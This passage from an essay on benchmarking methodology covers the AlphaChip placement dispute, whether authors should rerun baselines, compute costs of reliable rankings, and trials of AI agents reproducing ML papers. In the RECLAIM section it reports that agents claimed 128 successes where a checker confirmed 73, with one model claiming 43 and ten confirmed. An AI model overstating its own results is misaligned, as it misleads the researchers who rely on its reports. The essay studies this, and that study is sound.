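Commercial software had the shortest wires on eight of the nine circuits. Goldie and colleagues call this comparison inappropriate because the program is secret and, they say, came out years after their method. The critics replied that the tool had been available since 2019, and that its 2019 version produced wires 13 per cent shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip did on Ariane at 7 nanometres. AlphaChip had less total negative slack in that comparison. In a blind study at Google in 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program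 by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Both results may be right, since the blocks and the criteria differed, but licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details.

Google also cites AlphaChip's use in production, where it supplied 10 block layouts for one TPU generation, 15 for the next and 25 for the one after. Markov suggests that a company may use its own tools even when they are inferior, especially on unimportant blocks. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU is too valuable for that, which is plausible. Production use is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are usable, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse on the same blocks.

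Newer research hasn't settled the dispute. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement-learning methods often fall short of expert layouts, and they attribute this to the reward. They instead learn a reward from finished expert layouts. They compare their method with other learned methods and a conventional program, but not with AlphaChip or the improved annealer.

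### What could settle it

Much of this argument could have been avoided if Google had released its annealing code and a complete modern test circuit in 2021, because outsiders could then have checked the baseline without rebuilding it. The release of the weights in 2024 similarly let the critics measure the effect of pre-training instead of arguing about it.

The two sides would also need to agree on which version of AlphaChip to test. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, to place the standard cells. The critics kept the older procedure in their main comparison because they were testing the claims of the *Nature* paper. Their results therefore apply to the 2021 method run with later code and weights, and the current version may do better.

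A decisive test would begin with a protocol that both sides accept before anyone sees a score. Each side would prepare its own method, including any pre-training, and hand the finished program to a third party. AlphaChip would first have to match an agreed score on a circuit that Google knows well, which would settle whether the version being tested is faithful to the original. The third party would then run both programs on new circuits in a modern technology, with the same computing budget and at least ten runs each. The protocol would define the main result as the final measurements from commercial software and specify how to count runs that fail to converge.

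Repeated runs are affordable. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give, ten runs of the pre-trained AlphaChip on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres would cost about $21,000, and ten runs of annealing about $360. Google could also run the critics' open annealer on its private TPU blocks and let an outside auditor check the scores. This would test AlphaChip on the chips it was made for without publishing their designs.

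## Should authors rerun the baselines? The argument, premise by premise

Rerunning a simple heuristic eliminated the reported advantage of five learned policies in optical networks, but rerunning AlphaChip started a long dispute about whether the critics had run it properly. The dangers of copying numbers are therefore not enough to justify the common advice that authors should rerun their baselines. The argument for that advice has five premises.

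1. A comparison with a copied number mixes the effect of the new method with the effects of other differences between the two experiments.
2. Running all the methods in a shared setting removes those differences.
3. Whoever reruns the rival methods will run them well.
4. What people learn from the rerun is worth its cost.
5. It is worth knowing which method ranks higher.

Therefore, authors should rerun their baselines in a shared setting.

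All five are open to objection, and the objections are good enough to change the conclusion.

### Do copied numbers always mislead?

Authors don't need to rerun the baselines if the problem and the evaluation protocol are fixed. Suppose a paper publishes a 23,000 km tour of 1,000 cities. Anyone can check the length by adding up the distances, and it means the same in every later paper. An author with a 22,900 km tour can copy the old figure and correctly say that the new tour is shorter. But the copied figure doesn't show that the new program is better at finding short tours, because the length a program achieves also depends on the time limit, the processor and the tuning. A competition such as AlgoPerf fixes most of these too, so its old scores stay comparable as long as its rules and hardware stay the same.

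Copying a baseline's number is also safe if the new method's lead over it is larger than the most that differences in problem, code, tuning, measurement and chance could have added to that lead. If all the differences favour the old method, they added nothing, and any lead is enough. For example, one of the recreated optical-network problems was harder than the original, which made the heuristic's win on it more convincing.

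But authors seldom know D. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the published best averages alone differ by almost 2,000 points, so a lead of 1,500 over one of them is weak evidence that a new method is better. The premise holds for most comparisons in reinforcement learning, though it is false as a general rule.

### Is a shared setting neutral?

Whoever proposes a new method usually chooses the problem and the protocol that all the methods share, and may have spent months developing the new method on those same tasks. The choice can favour one method without any dishonesty, as when a batch size of 5,000 steps for every method put TRPO at a disadvantage.

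Task weights are one such choice, and they can change which method scores best, as they did at the three invented junctions. This example is also invented, and its scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

In a 2024 position paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan and colleagues examine a way to set the weights without leaving the choice to the author. The proposal, from David Balduzzi and others, uses a game to choose them. One player picks a method, or a mixture of methods, to make the average score high, while an opponent picks the weights to keep it low. Here the opponent chooses 0.4 for task 1 and 0.6 for task 2, and both methods score 0.66. Neither method can win through a favourable choice of weights, but a method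 that did better on both tasks would still come first.

With 100 runs of each algorithm on each task, Jordan and colleagues found that the rule made the confidence intervals about a fifth wider than equal weights did. It also can't correct a biased list of tasks.

Authors can avoid the problem more simply by running both methods in the rival's published setting as well as in their own. If the new method wins in both, the authors' choice of setting doesn't explain its success. If it wins only in their own, they have learned something about where it helps. Similarly, the team behind BBF, an Atari agent, was competing on the 100,000-step benchmark, but Castro notes that they also ran BBF for longer to make sure that it didn't suit only short runs.

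The premise therefore needs a limit: a result from one shared setting may not hold in another that someone else might reasonably have chosen.

### Will the rivals get a fair run?

An author who spends a week improving a baseline can only make the new method look worse by comparison. Even honest authors are likely to search for a bug when their own method scores badly and to accept the result when a rival method does. Reviewers see only the final table, so they can't tell whether anyone tried to improve the baseline.

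This can make a rerun worse than a copied number. In most of the seven language-model papers that Chandak and colleagues examined, the official score for the starting model would have been a fairer baseline than the authors' own measurement. Authors who rerun a baseline should therefore print the published score beside their own and explain any large gap.

Using the rival's published settings stops an author from choosing bad ones, but those settings may not suit the new problem, just as Rainbow's usual ones didn't suit short Atari runs. They may not even be good for the old problem. Castro and Johan Obando-Ceron found in 2021 that DQN improved significantly when they changed only its optimiser, from the original RMSProp to the newer Adam. A new method that beats the 2015 version of DQN may therefore do so only because that version used RMSProp. It is sensible to report the rival's results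 with both the original settings and retuned ones, using the same tuning budget for the rival as for the new method.

Authors can also consult the rival method's inventors, who may quickly spot a mistake that an outsider would miss. Tianshou's developers, for example, traced their library's poor Atari scores to a misleading code example. Inventors want their method to score well, which helps offset the author's interest in seeing it score badly. But they may not answer, and they shouldn't be able to block results they dislike. An author could send them the configuration before the final runs, set a deadline for comments and publish any reply.

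Third parties have no new method to promote, and they sometimes find what authors and reviewers missed. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) describes a paper that won an outstanding-paper award at the ICML conference in 2022. The winning paper claimed that data condensation, which replaces a training set with a much smaller artificial one, could protect privacy while still producing accurate models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the method and found that it protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and a standard technique from 2016 outperformed it.

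Third parties can have their own interests, however, and the dispute over chip placement shows how hard it is to prove that a copy is faithful. A calibration run helps because it tests whether the copy reproduces the published score on the published problem, regardless of anyone's motives. But it can't show that the rival method was well tuned for a new problem. The researchers who recreated the optical-network problems avoided this difficulty by not retraining the learned policies.

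Competitions deal with motives best, because the person who prepares each method wants it to win. But they cover only the methods that somebody enters, and a 2017 algorithm whose inventors have moved on has nobody to tune it.

The premise is therefore false if it means that authors can be trusted to run rival methods well. Authors can make it true of a particular paper by doing a calibration run, matching the tuning budgets and publishing the code.

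### How much computing does a reliable ranking take?

Running one baseline as often as the new method doubles the computation, and running five multiplies it by six. The extra computation is trivial for a routing heuristic, but few groups could manage it for a language model with tens of billions of parameters.

Jordan and colleagues argue that a rigorous comparison needs far more computation than this, because a handful of runs doesn't give a reliable ranking. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on each of 14 small, classic tasks. The total was over 37 million runs, enough to treat the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, by drawing from the stored scores. A study failed if any algorithm's true overall score lay outside the study's 95 per cent confidence interval for that algorithm.

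With equal weights, the intervals were too unreliable to use below about 100 runs, and many highly cited papers use one to five. With weights from the game, the intervals were reliable with far fewer runs, but only because they were too wide to distinguish between the algorithms. Finding the best of the eight could take 1,000 runs or more per task unless one algorithm was clearly ahead.

The table applies this to eight algorithms on 14 tasks. Five minutes is a quick run on a small task, and seven hours is about the average for PPO on an Atari game in Hundal and colleagues' comparison of five libraries.

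| Runs per algorithm and task | Total runs | Time at 5 minutes per run | Time at 7 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 560 | 47 hours | 3,920 hours |
| 100 | 11,200 | 933 hours | 78,400 hours |
| 1,000 | 112,000 | 9,333 hours | 784,000 hours |

The largest figure is about 89 years on one processor. Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking is impractical without thousands of processor cores and an algorithm that runs in minutes.

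This is a strong argument against confident rankings, but it doesn't justify copying baseline results. A copied average from five runs is just as noisy as a new one, and usually comes with less information about the noise. An author who can do only five runs still does better to do them in a shared setting, and should then make a weaker claim. Picking the best of eight algorithms is also harder than testing whether one new method beats one or two old ones, which is what most papers do. Jordan and colleagues found that comparing fewer algorithms often made the best one easier to identify, except when the top algorithms performed similarly.

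### How much of the labour can AI agents do?

Someone also has to install old software, find missing settings and work out why a score is too low. AI agents can now do part of this work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers picked the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim and set in advance the score that would count as success. The agents received the paper, whatever its authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

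| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The best agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the papers with code and Muse Spark 1.2 on those without. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the rates are rough. The 15 per cent is five papers out of 33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 31 per cent.

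A separate language model checked the logs and outputs of the 400 attempts and confirmed 73 successes. The average attempt cost about $12, which works out to $66 per success and is very cheap compared with a researcher's time. But it is hard to tell which attempts succeeded. The agents claimed 128 successes, including 43 by MiniMax-M2.7, while the checker confirmed ten of that model's runs. The checker is also imperfect: its F1 score for agreement with human graders on which runs had succeeded was 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement.

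Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their allowance on average. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to skip the calibration run and write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before using much computing time on it.

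Another 76 attempts followed the right procedure and still missed the target score. No human tried the same papers on the same computers, so these misses could come from the agents, chance, the hardware or errors in the papers. For a rough comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project by Edward Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64 per cent, without the authors' code, though the papers and the standard of success were different. A low rate without code may also reflect badly on the papers. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, suggests that if nobody can get the result without the code, the paper may have failed to explain what produced it.

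These rates understate what agents could do in 2026, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. They also note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents rerun code already known to work. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent matched all 158 of its targets in 12 runs on four papers. But the agent itself divided each paper into targets, and it did so differently when it repeated a paper. How closely its numbers agreed with the published ones also varied.

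Even an agent that passed every test of this kind would have done only the calibration run. The author still has to move the baseline to a new setting and tune it there, with no published score to aim for.

### Two thousand papers in 19 days

The machine-learning company Hugging Face organised a much larger trial with alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the trial ran from 15 July to 2 August and offered $4,000 in computing credits to people whose agents reproduced papers from that year's ICML conference. The company's *Reproducing ICML 2026* told agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper had no code, and to label small-scale tests as "toy" results.

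The 1,221 participants submitted 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and counted 266 papers, or 12 per cent, as fully reproduced. It found at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

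The judge graded the evidence in each logbook and did not establish whether each claim was true, so the 23 per cent is not an error rate for ICML papers. Someone replying to a forum post by ProCreations, the entrant in second place on the leaderboard, found 405 claims that the same judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 exactly, at 60 network widths, and found that the result failed there. Another entrant tested four values from 0.1 to 0.5 at three widths, saw a miss near 0.66, and attributed it to slow convergence. Both logbooks supported their own verdicts, but the test at 2/3 was the better experiment.

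The scoring rules also rewarded quantity. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim and one for a toy result. An entrant could replace a paper's commercial language model with a similar open one and still earn full points, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. Some entries did little to test the research. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a small Claude model ten mathematics problems to test a system that divides a language model's work between a local device and the cloud. Another entry, *Falsification logbook*, declared all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning false without running any model. It recalculated figures from the paper's own tables and found, for instance, a drop of 35 per cent where the paper gave 45. Such an error is worth correcting, but recalculating it doesn't test whether a new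 experiment would support the paper.

The trial found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a program whose loss function differed from the one in the paper's theory, and test scores distorted by padding tokens. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began to correct their papers. On review, some of the supposed falsifications were wrong. Agents can evidently search thousands of papers for likely errors at little cost, but people have to check what they find.

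### What authors release, and what they gain from reruns

How much labour agents save depends on what authors publish. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found that only 13 per cent were empirical papers with usable data but no code. Much less is available in heuristic optimisation. For *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues read 168 papers published between 2016 and 2025 in one track of the field's main conference.

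- 62 papers (37 per cent) offered any material beyond the paper itself, and for some of these it was only an extra PDF.
- 11 papers (7 per cent) gave links that no longer worked.
- 25 papers (15 per cent) used automated tuning.
- 3 papers (2 per cent) provided enough for someone to attempt a full reproduction without writing to the authors.

Random seeds were among the details authors most often left out. How fully papers reported their experiments did not change significantly over the ten years. The study measured only what authors made available, so a paper with nothing to download may still have correct results. But anyone who wants to rerun its method will have to rebuild it, and the agents in *RECLAIM* did worst at that task.

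Rerunning baselines can also earn a researcher less career credit than new work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field mainly rewards novelty, and that reproducibility studies offer no new architecture or record score. It announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018, will be an official track at NeurIPS 2026. Failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* adds that the journal *TMLR* must first accept a study, and that the study will not appear in the conference proceedings. The track gives outsiders a better reason to check published work, but it does little to change what authors do before they submit a paper.

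The premise that rerunning baselines is practical therefore holds for methods that need little compute and have working code, and it is becoming true of more methods as agents improve. It is still false for the largest training runs, and often for baselines without code.

### Is a ranking worth knowing?

A ranking shows which method did better but not why. In *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong* (1995), J. N. Hooker argued that researchers should spend less effort on contests between algorithms and more on controlled experiments that explain how algorithms behave. Hooker called this "scientific testing", and Jordan and colleagues use the same term. They found that of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 contained benchmark comparisons and only 51 contained a scientific test.

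Castro agrees, and points out that hardly anyone studies Atari games to build better Atari players. Researchers hope the techniques will be useful elsewhere, but an engineer can't tell from a high score which part of an agent to carry over to a new problem. A benchmark can still help engineers find that out after scores on it have stopped rising.

Jordan and colleagues give an example that concerns exploration, the search for rewards the agent has not yet found. One common technique pays the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions:

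reward + β / √n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. Another technique starts each episode in a state the agent has visited before, and picks rarely visited states more often. Jordan and colleagues asked whether the two techniques improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only along the routes it usually takes, whereas a contest would compare the techniques' scores.

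They used a small maze of four rooms with two goals. One goal was ten steps from the start and paid 5, and the other was 17 steps away and paid 10. In a maze this small, a computer can calculate the best achievable return from every square, v*(s). They compared it with the return that the agent's policy would earn from the same square, v(s), and added up the errors:

distance = √( Σₛ (v(s) − v*(s))² )

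An agent that knows only one good route can have both a high score and a large distance. After 100 runs of each method, the exploration techniques had improved the policy over more of the maze than ordinary learning had. Restarting from rare states did this best, and worked about as well as starting from randomly chosen squares. None of the methods came close to the best values, perhaps because the learning rate stayed constant, which another experiment could test.

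An engineer can use this result to decide whether to vary a robot's starting points. Varied starts are worth trying if the robot has to cope with being put down anywhere, but may not be if it always starts from the same dock. The experiment used only one maze and a learner that needed no neural network, so the finding may not carry over to larger problems. It also compared several methods in a shared setting, where bad code or unequal tuning could have spoiled it just as easily, so explanatory experiments like this one need fair baselines as much as contests do.

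Rankings also have uses that explanations don't replace. Someone who has to install a traffic controller at a set of junctions next month needs to know which one works best there, and can wait to learn why. A surprising ranking can also show researchers where an explanation is needed. MBPO's poor results on the DeepMind tasks led Barkley and Fridovich-Keil to find the two faults in its design. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea still works outside the controlled experiment, but would not accept them as the only evidence for it.

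### Test problems with a known best policy

A ranking also doesn't show how good the winner is. The best of five methods may be close to perfect, or all five may be terrible. In optimisation, researchers can tell the difference by using test functions with a known minimum, but for most reinforcement-learning tasks nobody knows the best possible return. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the optimal solution first and then constructing a task that has it.

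A one-dimensional case shows how. Let the state be a number s, which the agent tries to keep near zero by choosing an action a. The next state is

s′ = f(s) + a + noise

where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ². Each step costs 1.5s² + a², and the discount factor is 0.5. The designer wants the lowest possible expected cost from state s to be V*(s) = 2s² + 2σ², and has to find a rule f that makes this true. Leaving out the noise terms, which cancel, the best action must satisfy

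2s² = 1.5s² + min over a of [ a² + 0.5 × 2(f(s) + a)² ]

The bracket is smallest at a = −f(s)/2, where it equals f(s)²/2. The equation then becomes f(s)² = s², which f(s) = s satisfies. The designer now has a problem whose best policy is known to be a = −s/2.

Any other policy can be scored against the minimum. The cost of doing nothing is 3s² + 3σ², 50 per cent above the minimum, and the cost of choosing a = −s is 2.5s² + 2.5σ², 25 per cent above it. An ordinary benchmark would show only that the second policy beats the first.

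With more dimensions, many rules f satisfy the equation, and the designer can pick ones that behave like a jointed robot arm or a vehicle. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five standard algorithms on such problems. The table shows the average excess cost for three of them on the robot arm, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost.

| Where the arm starts | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied positions | 332 | 165 | 59 |
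| Always the same position | 65 | 1,510 | 1,530 |

TD3 has the best average with varied starts and the worst with a fixed start. Its lead in the first row is uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps the other two, but PPO's lead in the second row is clear. A ranking would report a winner in each row, but the absolute scores show that even the winners have about 60 times the cost of the best policy, which matters more than their order.

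A comparison can be unfair even when the optimum is known. Ibrahim and colleagues say they matched the amount of training, but later mention that PPO and another algorithm, A2C, had substantially more experience on the vehicle task. PPO's large lead on that task is therefore weaker evidence that it is the better algorithm than it seems.

The method also limits which problems researchers can build. In the March paper, the costs are quadratic, the noise is Gaussian, the action enters the equation linearly and there are no constraints. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. It allows other kinds of noise, actions with nonlinear effects, and problems in which the best policy switches abruptly from one behaviour to another. It also covers agents that see only part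 of the state. For a fair score, such an agent has to be compared with the best policy that uses the same limited information. Otherwise, the missing information would count as a failure to learn.

No extension removes the basic limitation that the designer must be free to choose the dynamics. The dynamics of a city's traffic or an Atari game are already fixed, so nobody can adjust them to fit a convenient answer. An absolute score on a constructed arm measures only how well an algorithm solves constructed arms. Traffic in Salt Lake City belongs to a different family of problems, and comparison with good baselines is still the best test available of how well an algorithm would do there.

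### What remains of the argument

The objections don't justify the routine use of copied numbers, but they do replace "authors should rerun their baselines" with something narrower:

*Suppose authors claim that their method outperforms an existing one. Unless they can show that the existing score comes from the same problem and evaluation protocol, or that the remaining differences are too small to change the order, they should run the strongest rival they can afford in a shared setting. Their copy of the rival should first give its published score on its published problem, and should then get the same tuning budget as the new method. If the new method wins by more than chance would explain, the authors may claim that it did better, as implemented and tuned, on the problems tested or on the distribution from which they drew them.*

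Authors who can't meet these conditions can still report a baseline score copied from another paper, as long as they label it as copied and don't claim to have beaten that baseline. If they rerun a baseline, get a lower score than the published one, and can't find out why, they should report both scores and not claim that either method is better.
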